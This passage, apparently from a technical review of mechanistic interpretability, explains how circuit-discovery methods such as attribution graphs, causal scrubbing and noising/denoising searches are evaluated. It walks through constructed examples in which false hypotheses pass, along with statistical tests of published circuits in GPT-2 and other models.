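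Anthropic has since extended the graphs to attention, which a post on its Transformer Circuits Thread describes as a significant improvement on the original method. The attention score is the product of a query and a key. Both are sums of contributions from features, so the score is a sum with one term for each pair of a query feature and a key feature. A later post applies this to induction heads that match related words, such as antonyms or "aunt" and "uncle", instead of identical ones. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features, which Ameisen and colleagues had identified as the drawback of this approach.

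Labelling the features remains difficult. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describe two features that are active when a model answers a question about the colour of grass, and both seem to represent "green". Inhibiting one changes the answer to "Red", while inhibiting the other has no effect. The second feature mostly connects to features for numerical colour codes, and inhibiting it does change how the model answers "What is the hex value of green?" So a label based on the texts that activate a feature can correctly describe when the feature is active without correctly describing what it does.

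Anthropic then gave a language model ten groups of similar features and asked it to pick the feature in each group that would change the output. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.5, the model scored 0.457 when it saw texts that activate each feature, and 0.381 when it also saw the downstream features.

Transcoders have improved only slightly on some measures. One is the replacement score, the share of influence on the output that comes through paths from the input tokens. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reports a score of 0.617 for a cross-layer transcoder whose layers share one budget of active features, compared with 0.577 when each layer has its own fixed limit and the total is the same. In the shared-budget transcoder, the other 38% of the influence starts at error terms, which have no interpretation.

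Other researchers question whether transcoders are necessary. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) traces circuits through the model's own MLP neurons and reproduces some of Anthropic's findings. According to *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), more than half of the feature activations in late layers come from features that closely match single neurons. Transcoders were better at reconstructing activations and recovering fine-grained concepts, but a pruned set of neurons gave a more faithful replacement model. This matters for ranking paths because a path through neurons runs through the original network rather than a transcoder's approximation of it.

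### Circuits for single prompts

*Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2026) also explains one answer at a time, but uses the original model's heads and MLPs. Wu and Barez estimate each edge's effect from gradients, keep the highest-scoring edges, and give the other edges their values from a corrupted version of the prompt. This combines both approaches, since they use contribution scores to choose the circuit and then test it with an ablation, although only on one input.

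Edge scores from a single prompt were unreliable. On the indirect object task, 1,000-edge circuits built from these scores recovered less than half of GPT-2 small's performance on each sentence. A circuit of the same size built from scores averaged over the dataset recovered about 65% of performance on the whole dataset. Wu and Barez attribute the poor single-prompt results to noisy gradients and non-additive edge effects.

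Their solution is to write nine paraphrases of the prompt, compute edge scores for all ten versions, and build a circuit from each. They test all ten circuits on the original prompt and keep the best. If M is the model's performance on the prompt, M′ its performance on the corrupted prompt and C the circuit's performance, the measure is

NDF = 1 − min(|M − C| / |M − M′|, 1).

Normalised deviation faithfulness (NDF) penalises a circuit for doing better than the model as well as for doing worse. On one marketing question, the model scored −0.04, the corrupted prompt −0.16 and the circuit 0.10. The usual measure, the share of performance recovered, was 215%, while the NDF was 0.

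On multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, circuits with 5,000 of the 386,713 edges in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had an average NDF of 0.6. Without paraphrases, circuits needed about 200,000 edges to reach that level. Part of the improvement may come from selection, because the best of ten circuits is chosen using the same prompt and measure as the reported score.

Two further results suggest that the selection is not purely luck. In one indirect object example with 500 edges per circuit, 66 edges appeared in every circuit. In a test of gender bias, the researchers zeroed the gender-related features they found in each circuit. This reduced the model's bias by 0.81 logits for the best circuits and 0.23 for the worst, and the reduction per feature was also larger for the best circuits.

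*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* addresses why a head attends where it does, which the original attribution graphs don't explain. Its method, ACC++, needs a single run of the model and no counterfactual prompt. It splits each earlier component's output into directions that the head's query and key weights can read, and treats each component-direction pair as a candidate signal. It scores the signals by their effect on the attention weight, then removes them, starting with the highest-scoring, until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed signals become edges, and the procedure repeats at the heads they came from.

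On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, the graphs averaged 85 nodes and 154 edges, and their structure varied with the order of the names. In GPT-2 small, 63% of the signals passed an automated interpretability test, but only 31% did in the larger Gemma-2 2B. Removing a signal tests only whether the head's attention on that prompt depends on it, so the result does not establish an effect on the model's answer. ACC++ also does not trace what causes an MLP to write a signal, so its graphs omit the part of the computation that transcoders were designed to explain.

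## Constructed examples in which a false hypothesis passes

A test over many inputs gives stronger evidence than a perturbation on one prompt, but a false hypothesis can still pass it. A developer of causal scrubbing described the method as a way to compute a prediction, in a comment on *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing*, a 2023 study of small artificial graphs. If the hypothesis is right, making all the swaps it permits should leave the network's average output unchanged. A failed prediction shows that something in the hypothesis is wrong, but a successful one doesn't prove the hypothesis, because false hypotheses can also make true predictions.

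### Guessing a hash

Redwood Research gives an example based on a hash function, whose output nobody can guess without computing it. Each input is a number and a mode, which is EASY or HARD equally often. The model either guesses the last bit of the number's hash or answers "I don't know".

| Mode | Correct | Incorrect | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASY | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| HARD | 10 | −20 | 0 |

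A model that can't compute hashes guesses correctly half the time. Guessing therefore scores an average of (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5 in EASY mode and (10 − 20)/2 = −5 in HARD mode. The model's best strategy is to guess in EASY mode and answer "I don't know" in HARD mode, for an average score of (0.5 + 0)/2 = 0.25 across the two modes.

The false hypothesis is that the model outputs its guess in EASY mode and the correct answer in HARD mode. Because the graph has only the inputs and one output node, causal scrubbing replaces each input with a random one that has the same output under the hypothesis, runs the model on it, and scores its answer using the original input's mode and hash. In this example, 0 and 1 are equally common among both guesses and correct answers.

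- For a HARD input whose correct answer is 1, half of the matching inputs are HARD inputs with the answer 1. The model says "I don't know" on these and scores 0. The other half are EASY inputs on which it guesses 1, which is correct for the original input and scores 10. The average is 5.
- For an EASY input on which the model guesses 1, half of the matching inputs are again HARD and score 0. On the other half the model guesses 1, as it did originally, and earns the usual 0.5. The average is 0.25.

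The scrubbed score is (5 + 0.25)/2 = 2.625, more than ten times the true score, although the model never computes the answer in HARD mode. Whoever runs the test supplies that information, because they must compute the hashes to find inputs that match under the hypothesis.

A careful researcher would be suspicious of a score so far above the model's own. In a larger hypothesis, though, the surplus of 2.375 could offset the drop in score from leaving out something important, so that the total would look right.

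### Omissions that improve the score

Leaving out a harmful part can also inflate a hypothesis's score. Redwood Research describes a network with a rule of thumb that doesn't always apply, and other parts that suppress it. On a dataset where the rule always applies, those parts only do harm. Suppose the rule adds 3 to the right answer's score, a helper adds 1, and an inhibitor subtracts 1. If resampling makes the last two average zero, a hypothesis that includes only the rule gives the correct total of 3, even though it omits two of the three parts.

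Redwood's example from a real model is the negative name movers in GPT-2 small. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) reports a related effect when heads' outputs are replaced with their outputs on prompts with unrelated names. Replacing the outputs of all 144 heads lowered the logit difference by 3.68, less than replacing only those of the 26 heads in the published circuit. When only the circuit's heads are replaced, the remaining heads evidently lower the logit difference further.

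Comparing outputs input by input can miss parts of the computation that a hypothesis leaves out. In the discussion below Redwood's appendix, one participant gave the example of a network that computes sin(x) + sin(x) − sin(x). Under the hypothesis that only the first term matters, causal scrubbing gives the other two terms the same random input r. The output is then sin(x) + sin(r) − sin(r) = sin(x), which matches the original network's output on every input.

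Random error can also shrink when a test samples parts of the error separately. The neuron from the parenthesis section that represents two variables at once has an interference term N, with mean zero and variance V. Rewriting N as N/2 + N/2 changes nothing in the network, where the two halves are always equal. But if the test takes the halves from different inputs, each has variance V/4 and their sum has variance V/2. If this noise is the only source of squared error, the measured loss is half the true loss, or a tenth of it with ten equal pieces.

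Because of the shared draws described earlier, this happens only when the halves feed different nodes. A similar effect occurred in a trained model, the parenthesis checker, where drawing terms from different strings raised the score from 77% to 84%.

### Errors that cancel in an average

*Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* tests the method on graphs built so that their workings are known, to check whether it ranks hypotheses correctly. It does on one task, where the graph adds four digits in the order ((x₀ + x₁) + x₂) + x₃. The paper tries all 24 possible orders as hypotheses. The correct order has a loss of zero, as does the one that only swaps the first two digits. The loss rises as the hypothesis gets more of the intermediate sums wrong. Shuffling the labels gives a loss of 68.2.

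The next graph adds up a list whose last element is 1 or −1, then adds 2 by mistake, so its average absolute error is 2. The false hypothesis is that the last element doesn't matter, so causal scrubbing replaces it at random.

| Original last element | Replacement | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | 4 |
| −1 | −1 | 2 |

The four cases are equally likely and their errors average 2, so the hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss. This is possible because the graph mistakenly adds 2. Without that mistake, the errors would be 0, 2, 2 and 0, and the average would rise from 0 to 1. Even with the extra 2, squared error would show that the hypothesis is false, because it would rise from 4 to 6.

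The other example uses two bits. The correct answer is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same, but the graph returns the first bit, so it is right half the time. Under the false hypothesis that it returns the second bit, causal scrubbing randomises the first, and the graph is still right half the time. The measured loss was 0.50 before scrubbing and 0.51 after. This case is less worrying than the other because shuffled labels also gave a loss of 0.50. The graph therefore had no better-than-chance performance to explain, and calculating the percentage recovered would require dividing by zero.

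The researchers recommend looking at the loss on individual inputs instead of the average. One commenter wanted to go further and compare the scrubbed outputs with the network's own outputs instead of the labels, arguing that a part that makes no difference to average loss on one dataset may determine how well the network does on another. A developer of causal scrubbing defended average loss on the grounds described earlier, that an explanation shouldn't have to reproduce noise. This is fair when the discrepancies are noise, but in the summing example they aren't, because the graph adds the last element correctly every time.

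### The same outputs from a different algorithm

The study also tested a graph that decides whether 1/x₀ is less than 1/x₁, on numbers from 1 to 9. The hypothesis had one node, "x₀ is greater than x₁", matched to the whole computation. Its scrubbed loss was 0, compared with 0.49 for random labels. The two expressions always agree on these inputs, so the hypothesis correctly describes the graph's output and is false only if it is taken to mean that the graph compares the numbers directly.

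The researchers concluded that causal scrubbing cannot distinguish hypotheses with the same input-output behaviour, such as two different sorting algorithms. A developer of the method called this too broad. Causal scrubbing checks each node only by its input-output behaviour, so a single node labelled "sort" fits any sorting algorithm. But if the interpretation graph divides quicksort into several nodes and the network actually uses merge sort, the test should fail because the intermediate values won't match. The researchers agreed that this was what they had meant.

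However, adding nodes doesn't always make a false hypothesis fail. Suppose the interpretation graph for the reciprocal example had separate nodes for x₀ and x₁, matched to the nodes that compute 1/x₀ and 1/x₁. Two inputs have the same x₀ exactly when they have the same 1/x₀, so this false hypothesis permits the same swaps as the correct one and still passes.

The difference could matter on new data. If x₀ is 1 and x₁ is −1, then x₀ is greater than x₁, but 1/x₀ is not less than 1/x₁. The researchers warn that an interpretation is no more reassuring than the worst algorithm that fits it.

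### Any majority is enough

In the examples so far, the hypothesis includes a false statement or the score hides an error. A hypothesis can also be incomplete even though every part it names matters and it reproduces every output. In an example from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, five nodes all compute the same yes-or-no answer, and the output follows the majority. If a hypothesis names only three of them, path patching gives the other two the counterfactual input. The three still agree and form a majority, so the output does not change and the average unexplained effect is zero.

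Of the 32 possible sets of voters, 16 contain a majority, and all 16 score perfectly, even though two of them can have just one voter in common. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues therefore read a low unexplained effect as evidence that the chosen paths are sufficient, not that they are complete. Their preference for hypotheses with fewer paths makes the problem worse, because it favours three voters over all five. The completeness criterion from the indirect object study would detect the omission, because removing one of the three named voters leaves four correct votes in the full network but only two in the circuit.

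They expect something similar in real networks when several related rules of thumb feed a function that levels off, such as a sigmoid. A few strong rules can push the function close to its limit, so the rest add almost nothing.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studies this kind of redundancy by treating connections as logic gates. An AND gate needs all its inputs, an OR gate needs only one, and each input to an ADDER gate contributes separately. Whether a search finds an input depends on the direction of the ablation. Noising runs the network on the reference input and replaces an activation with its counterfactual value. Denoising runs it on the counterfactual input and restores an activation to its reference value.

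The toy model has two heads. Each outputs 1 normally and 0 when ablated, except that one head outputs 1.5 in the ADDER version. The sum of the two outputs is s.

| Gate | Output | Both heads active | One active | Neither active | Effect of noising one | Effect of denoising one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | max(0, s − 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| OR | 1 − max(0, 1 − s) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
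| ADDER | max(0, s) | 2.5 | 1 or 1.5 | 0 | −1 or −1.5 | +1 or +1.5 |

Noising finds every input to an AND gate, and denoising finds every input to an OR gate. Either method finds every input to an ADDER. Bayat Makou and colleagues trace the AND and OR results to earlier work by Stefan Heimersheim and Neel Nanda.

Most circuit searches use noising. At an OR gate with two inputs, ACDC therefore keeps only the input edge it tests last. Methods that learn which edges to keep also end up with only one, and which one depends on their starting values. Gradient methods miss both edges because they estimate each edge's effect with all the others intact.

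A circuit can pass a faithfulness test or a completeness test while missing part of the mechanism. Chen and colleagues show that the smallest perfectly faithful circuit contains every AND and ADDER edge but only one edge from each OR gate. When researchers test completeness by deleting the circuit and checking that performance collapses, the smallest circuit that passes contains every OR and ADDER edge but only one edge from each AND gate.

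Their solution is to search by both noising and denoising, then sort the edges by which search found them. Edges found only by noising count as AND, those found only by denoising as OR, and those found by both as ADDER. If one search keeps many more edges than the other, some ADDER edges are misclassified, so they made the two circuits about the same size.

They tried this on GPT-2 small with three search methods, three tasks and circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges. The tasks were indirect objects, year comparisons and matching a word like "themselves" to its subject. They found the following:

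- Deleting the combined circuit damaged performance more than deleting a noising circuit of the same size. The gap was largest for the gradient method.
- The combined circuits were about as faithful as the noising circuits for ACDC and the mask-learning method, and more faithful for the gradient method. Circuits from denoising alone were less faithful.
- Repeated searches with different random seeds agreed more closely when they used both directions. On the indirect object task with 1,000 edges, pairs of noising circuits from the mask-learning method differed by about 90 more edges than pairs of combined circuits.

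In another test, which removed one or two edges into the same node, removing one OR edge had little effect. This partly follows from the classification, which counts an edge as OR only if the noising search left it out. The roles of the connected heads are better evidence. OR gates mostly received edges from heads with the same role, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head. AND gates combined different roles, such as a duplicate token head and a previous token head feeding an induction head.

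This method gets the five voters wrong. Noising one voter leaves four correct votes, and denoising one voter gives only one correct vote, so neither changes the output. If ACDC tests the voters in the same order in both directions, it discards the first two each time and keeps the other three. The method then classifies those three as inputs to an ADDER and never finds the first two. Chen and colleagues say that any circuit can be represented as a combination of the three gates. A majority vote can be written that way, but only by adding intermediate gates that the network doesn't have.

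Vaidvanathan and colleagues replace the three categories with a number, the interaction term, which measures how much a part's effect depends on the rest of the network. They show that the effect of noising a part equals the effect of denoising it plus this term. In the toy model the interaction is +1 for AND, −1 for OR and 0 for ADDER, but in a trained network it can take any value. Noising misses the backup name movers because their interaction is negative. Denoising gives scores near zero to the duplicate token and previous token heads, which matter only when other heads are active.

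The size of the interaction also depends on the counterfactual prompts. In GPT-2 small, noising and denoising ranked the heads almost identically when the counterfactual prompt swapped the two names (rank correlation 0.92). The correlation was 0.51 with unrelated names, and 0.15 in the larger GPT-2 medium. The measured interaction is still zero for a single voter out of five. Vaidvanathan and colleagues show that replacing several parts together adds an interaction term for every group of two or more, and measuring parts one at a time cannot reveal these terms.

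### An adversary who adds detail

Redwood Research now thinks that no efficient procedure can reject every false explanation, because a new argument can always overturn an explanation that looked sound. It had hoped that causal scrubbing could check explanations as a proof checker checks proofs. Causal scrubbing treats things as unrelated unless the hypothesis relates them. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) describes the same principle in mathematics as a presumption of independence, which holds until someone gives an argument against it. The presumption is unsafe because ignoring a relation can raise a hypothesis's score, as the hash game and the divided noise show.

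Redwood Research therefore proposed letting an adversary supply the missing arguments. The adversary adds detail to the hypothesis, and if the score changes a lot, the original left out something important. This requires a way to join two hypotheses, which Redwood defines in two equivalent ways:

- The joined hypothesis permits a swap only if both of the original hypotheses permit it.
- If the two interpretation graphs have the same shape, each node of the joined graph holds a pair of values, one from each hypothesis.

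In the hash game, the adversary can add the mode to the hypothesis. A replacement input must then match the original in both mode and hypothesised output. HARD inputs are replaced only by other HARD inputs, on which the model says "I don't know", and EASY inputs only by EASY inputs with the same guess. The score falls from 2.625 to 0.25, which shows that the original hypothesis is false. The joined hypothesis still includes the false claim that the model knows the answer in HARD mode, but that claim has no effect, like the invented parts described earlier.

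The adversary can also expose the missing terms in sin(x) + sin(x) − sin(x) by adding only the negative term. The output becomes sin(x) + sin(r) − sin(x) = sin(r), which is unrelated to x. But the adversary can't show that a hypothesis with three of the five voters is incomplete, because adding the other two leaves the output correct.

Joining doesn't help with the two cancellation examples either. No matter how the adversary divides the inputs into smaller groups, a random draw within a group turns 1 into −1 as often as the reverse, so the errors still cancel. In the comments on *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing*, Buck Shlegeris suggested choosing the permitted swaps that make a hypothesis look worst, and thought this was equivalent to joining it with an adversary's hypothesis. Another participant pointed out that an adversary who can pick one replacement for a whole group has more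 power than joining provides. This is true for the sum with offset, but for the two bits, picking one replacement per group does no more damage than joining.

| Replacements | Average error, sum with offset | Average error, two bits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0.5 |
| Random, under the false hypothesis | 2 | 0.5 |
| Random, after joining with any added detail | 2 | 0.5 |
| Worst single choice for each group | 3 | 0.5 |
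| Worst choice for each input | 3 | 1 |

Choosing the worst replacement for every input shows that both hypotheses are false. It would also heavily penalize a nearly correct hypothesis, since the adversary could always pick the most damaging noise. One of the study's researchers expected a worst-case score to be a poorer measure of how wrong a hypothesis is.

Relying on an adversary alone also gives researchers no incentive to explain anything. A hypothesis that treats every detail of the input as important permits no swaps, so nothing the adversary adds can change its score. Redwood suggested limiting how much a hypothesis may reduce the randomness of the swaps but had not worked this out.

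Rewriting the graph creates a more basic problem. Suppose a network computes (x₁ + x₂)². The researcher expands this into x₁² + x₂² + 2x₁x₂ and treats the last term as noise. The adversary uses the equally correct form 2x₁² + 2x₂² − (x₁ − x₂)² and makes a claim about its last term. Neither graph has a node for the other's last term. A rule about which values of one term are interchangeable doesn't determine which swaps to allow at the other, so the two hypotheses can't be joined node by node.

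Forbidding rewrites would avoid the problem, but researchers need them to state many hypotheses, including the one about the parenthesis checker. Redwood credits most of the adversarial scheme to the Alignment Research Center. The center had worked on essentially this problem for some time and had not solved it when Redwood published the proposal in 2022. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* continues this line of work in a more general setting, seeking an algorithm that takes a set of heuristic arguments and returns an estimate that is reasonable given all of them.

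## Published circuits retested over many inputs

The indirect object circuit reproduces 87% of its model's performance, but that figure is hard to judge without a standard of comparison. Shi and colleagues therefore ran the same statistical tests on six circuits. Four come from trained models: the indirect object and year-comparison circuits in GPT-2 small, an induction circuit in a model with two attention layers, and the Python documentation circuit that Heimersheim and Janiak found. The other two come from transformers that a program called Tracr compiled from short pieces of code. One reverses a sequence, and the other computes the proportion of tokens so far that are the letter x. Researchers know the correct circuit in a compiled model, so these two show whether a sound circuit can pass the tests.

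### Three strict tests

A statistical test rejects its null hypothesis only if the data make it implausible. In the strict tests, the null hypothesis is that the circuit is ideal in some respect, so a circuit passes unless the test rejects that hypothesis. Here, s is the score on one prompt (such as the logit difference), M is the model, C is the circuit, and C̄ is the model with the circuit's edges ablated.

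For equivalence, the null hypothesis is that the circuit and the model are about equally likely to beat each other on a random prompt:

|P(s(C) > s(M)) − ½| < 0.1.

The statistic is the distance between ½ and the share of prompts on which the circuit beats the model. The size of the difference doesn't matter, so a circuit that always falls short of the model by 0.001 fails, while one that overshoots by 5 on half the prompts and undershoots by 5 on the rest passes. An exact copy of the model never beats it, so Shi and colleagues could not apply the calculation to the compiled circuits and counted them as equivalent.

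The null hypothesis of the independence test is that s(C̄) and s(M) are statistically independent. If the circuit contains everything the task needs, the score of the rest of the model should carry no information about the full model's score on the same prompt. The test statistic is the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, which also detects nonlinear relationships. Shi and colleagues shuffled the full model's scores among the prompts many times to see how large the statistic gets by chance. The p-value is the share of shuffles that gave a larger statistic than the real pairing.

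Testing minimality requires a standard for how much an edge should matter. Shi and colleagues measured the average absolute change in score when they removed an edge from the circuit. For comparison, they added a random path to the circuit and measured the change from removing one of the new edges. They repeated this 1,000 or 10,000 times to estimate the effect of removing a presumably useless edge. The null hypothesis for each edge in the circuit is that removing it has a larger effect than at least 90% of these comparison removals. The circuit fails the test if the data reject this hypothesis for any edge. Testing many edges raises the chance of a false rejection, so they divided the 5% significance level by the number of edges.

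| Test | Compiled (both) | Induction | Indirect object | Year comparison | Documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence (share of prompts the circuit wins) | Pass | Fail (3%) | Fail (24%) | Fail (7%) | Fail (10%) |
| Independence (p-value) | Pass (1.00) | Pass (0.67) | Fail (0.01) | Fail (0.00) | Fail (0.01) |
| Minimality | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Unclear |

It is unclear whether the documentation circuit passed the minimality test. The paper's main table lists it as passing, but the appendix lists it as failing, with fewer than half of its edges clearly better than the useless ones. Shi and colleagues also removed edges cumulatively, starting with the least important. They could remove about half of the year-comparison circuit and a fifth of the indirect object circuit with little effect on faithfulness.

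The induction circuit passed the independence test, but this is weak evidence because its dataset has only 40 sequences, and it is hard to reject any null hypothesis with so little data. The indirect object circuit had the same test statistic, 0.001, and failed. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real defect.

### Comparisons with random circuits

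Unlike the stricter tests, the looser tests start from the null hypothesis that the circuit is nothing special, and the circuit passes if the data reject it. To test sufficiency, Shi and colleagues drew 100 random circuits, building each from random walks between the input and the output until it reached a chosen size. The null hypothesis is that the published circuit is more faithful than a random one less than 90% of the time. To reject this at the usual 5% level, the published circuit has to be more faithful than at least 96 of the 100.

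All four circuits from trained models can pass this test. The induction and documentation circuits beat random circuits with 30% of the model's edges, and the two GPT-2 small circuits beat random circuits with 90%. Beating random circuits with 90% of the edges is weaker evidence than the percentage suggests, because even a random circuit of that size is likely to miss at least one edge of a large circuit. If each edge had an independent 90% chance of being kept, a random circuit would contain all of a given 10-edge circuit 35% of the time, but all of a 100-edge circuit only about once in 38,000 draws. Shi and colleagues therefore also estimated how often a random circuit contains the published one. Ideally, a random circuit would be as faithful as the published circuit if and only if it contained the published circuit. The induction circuit came closer to this ideal than the documentation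 circuit.

The test of partial necessity compares the damage from ablating the published circuit with that from ablating a random circuit of the same size. For all four published circuits, ablation did more damage than ablating random circuits drawn from the edges outside them. When the random circuits could include any edge in the model, ablating the documentation circuit no longer did more damage than ablating a random one.

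For the two GPT-2 small circuits, ablating the entire model did less damage than ablating the circuit alone when the substitute values came from similar prompts, but not when they were zero. Vaidvanathan and colleagues' result for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, described earlier, follows the same pattern. Shi and colleagues concluded that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality.

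The published circuits are far from random, but most are not ideal. Each circuit was tested on one dataset with one kind of ablation, and Shi and colleagues warn that other setups could give different results.

### What a fidelity score averages over

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, makes the setup part of the claim. Most scores for circuits and interpretation graphs can be written as

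θ = E[Y(X, I)],

where the input X comes from a stated distribution of inputs, the intervention I comes from a stated distribution of interventions, and Y is a score between 0 and 1. Changing either distribution changes θ, even if the network and the explanation stay the same.

Asiaee demonstrates this with a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The explanation is a reduced network that keeps the 256 units, out of 512 in one hidden layer, whose activations vary the most. Its score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of trials in which the reduced and original networks agree. In each trial, every kept unit has probability p of taking its value from a second image. The score is 99.0% with p = 0.1 but only 68.9% with p = 0.5. Both figures are correct for their value of p, so a fidelity of 99% means little unless p is also reported.

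The choice of score also affects measured fidelity, at least for severe interventions. In another comparison at p = 0.5, Asiaee measured a fidelity of 0.67 by counting matching predictions and 0.58 with a score based on KL divergence. At p = 0.2 or below, there was no detectable difference between the two scores.

### How many trials a claim needs

Any reported score is an estimate from a finite number of trials. For scores between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error that holds whatever their distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average of n independent trials is within

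√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

of θ. Suppose a researcher wants to know θ to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. Then δ = 0.05, and

n ≥ ln(40) / (2 × 0.05²) = 3.689 / 0.005 ≈ 738.

A margin of 0.01 requires 25 times as many trials, about 18,400.

This calculation is valid only if the researcher fixes n in advance. In practice, people check the result after 100 trials, then 500, and stop when it looks good. Each time they check, a 95% interval has up to a 5% chance of missing the true value, so someone who stops at a favourable result may be stopping at a miss. Across 20 separate experiments, the chance of at least one miss could be as high as 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The risk accumulates more slowly over repeated checks of one growing sample, because the results are correlated. But unless the score never varies, a researcher who checks after every trial and never stops is certain to see an interval that excludes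 the true value.

Asiaee's remedy is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that all contain θ at once with 95% probability. The simplest version divides the error allowance among all possible sample sizes. The interval after n trials uses δₙ = 6δ/(π²n²) in place of δ, and these allowances add up to δ over all n. This makes the intervals wider. After 738 trials the margin is 0.109 instead of 0.05, and reaching 0.05 takes 4,172 trials. Even when Asiaee compared the digit network with an exact copy of itself, which agrees every time, certifying a fidelity of at least 0.95 took 4,172 trials.

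A better method uses a gambling game to test each candidate value m for the true average θ. A gambler starts with 1 unit of capital and bets on every trial that θ differs from m. If θ equals m, the game is fair, and the chance that the capital ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20. The researcher can therefore rule out any m for which the capital reaches 20 units, no matter when this happens.

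In the exact-copy example, if m is a disagreement rate of 5%, the method limits each bet so that an agreement multiplies the capital by at most 1 + ½ × 0.05 = 1.025. At that rate the capital passes 20 after 122 trials. Asiaee reports a slightly higher count, 125, because the gambler starts with smaller bets. The method saves this many trials because it benefits when scores barely vary, whereas the Hoeffding margin depends only on n.

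### The indirect object circuit again

Asiaee applied both methods to GPT-2 small. Each trial runs the model on a corrupted prompt and restores the circuit's heads to their activations on the clean prompt. If g is the logit difference, the recovery is

(g_patched − g_corrupted) / (g_clean − g_corrupted),

with values below 0 counted as 0 and values above 1 counted as 1. The table gives the number of trials needed to certify an average recovery above each threshold, with a limit of 2,000.

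| Heads restored | Average recovery | Above 0.90, Hoeffding | Above 0.90, betting | Above 0.95, betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.964 | Not reached | 110 | 840 |
| 7 | 0.959 | Not reached | 118 | 1,545 |
| 9 | 0.970 | 1,973 | 104 | 413 |
| 11 | 0.971 | 1,954 | 104 | 369 |
| 13 | 0.972 | 1,875 | 102 | 357 |

After 2,000 trials, the margin was about 0.07 with the Hoeffding method and 0.005 with the betting method. The Hoeffding method could not certify any of the circuits above 0.95.

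These scores are not comparable with Wang and colleagues' 87%, which came from isolating the circuit. The three heads in the smallest set are name movers, which act near the end of the computation, so their clean activations already contain whatever the earlier heads contributed. Restoring them therefore recovers 96% of the behaviour without showing how the model identified the right name. Capping the score at 1 also hides overshoot, so Gao and Gao's set of 189 heads could get a perfect score even though it more than doubled its model's margin.

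Asiaee acknowledges that a certificate concerns only the estimate, so a precisely estimated score may still be unsuitable. The intervals also don't account for selection. If a researcher tests K circuits and reports the best, each interval needs an error allowance of δ/K, as in the minimality test. This correction applies to most automated searches, including those that keep the best of several candidate circuits for a single prompt.

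Researchers may also want to concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail. A plain average would then estimate the wrong quantity, so they must weight each result by the intervention's probability under the stated distribution divided by its probability under the one actually used. Asiaee mixes the two distributions so that no weight becomes very large. This method keeps the estimate unbiased but did not save trials in the digit experiments. To show that one explanation's fidelity was below 0.70, ordinary random sampling needed a median of 88 trials, and a sampler that learned from past failures needed 118. To certify another explanation above 0.90, random sampling needed 1,217 trials and the learning sampler needed 3,800.

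### Explanations of random networks

Even when a circuit's score is precisely measured and above that of random circuits, the method that found it might find an equally convincing circuit in a network that had learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis found regions that appeared to respond, because it tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests.

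Méloux and colleagues propose comparing each finding with the results of the same method on networks that have the same architecture but random weights. Let T be any measure of how well the explanation fits, such as a circuit's faithfulness. If B random networks give the values T₁ to T_B, the p-value is

p = (1 + the number of random networks with Tᵢ ≥ T) / (B + 1).

They tried this on probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property of the text from a network's activations. At every layer of the language model BERT, probes predicted whether a film review was positive much better than guessing. But probes on 20 randomly initialised copies also did well, and no layer of the trained model was significantly better than the copies. In a similar test on parts of speech, only the middle layers were significantly better. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21,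 or 0.048, which is barely below the usual 5% threshold and would not remain significant after correcting for testing several layers.

The paper has no such experiment on circuits. Instead, Méloux and colleagues cite two other results. In their own exhaustive study of toy networks, they found many incompatible explanations, even when the weights were random. Denis Sutter and colleagues proved that existing causal abstraction methods can in general explain random networks.

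Applying the test to circuits would require choosing T carefully. The output of a random network may hardly depend on the prompt. Almost any subgraph would then reproduce that output, and the random networks would get excellent faithfulness scores. A measure that also required the circuit to perform the task would avoid this. Drori's experiment with nonsense answers, described earlier, is a related control that keeps the trained network but changes the task.

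Méloux and colleagues call passing a comparison with random networks a very low bar. They think the underlying problem is that the data often don't determine a unique explanation. In their framework, an interpretability task consists of a distribution of questions about the network, a class of allowed explanations, and a measure of error. The task is identifiable if exactly one allowed explanation has the lowest expected error, not counting differences the researcher has agreed to ignore. Finding a faithful subgraph is usually not identifiable, because several circuits can be equally faithful. More trials would make each circuit's score more precise but wouldn't help researchers choose between them.

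### Whether one task has one circuit

A network could also use different routes for different prompts. Most searches can't reveal this, because they average each edge's importance over a dataset and return one circuit. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (May 2026) tests circuit discovery on a dataset that deliberately mixes addition with entity binding. In the entity binding task, the model reads that the key is in box D and the rose is in box C, and has to say what box D contains. The table gives the faithfulness of circuits with 5% of the edges in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit matches the full model.

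| Prompts used for the search | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

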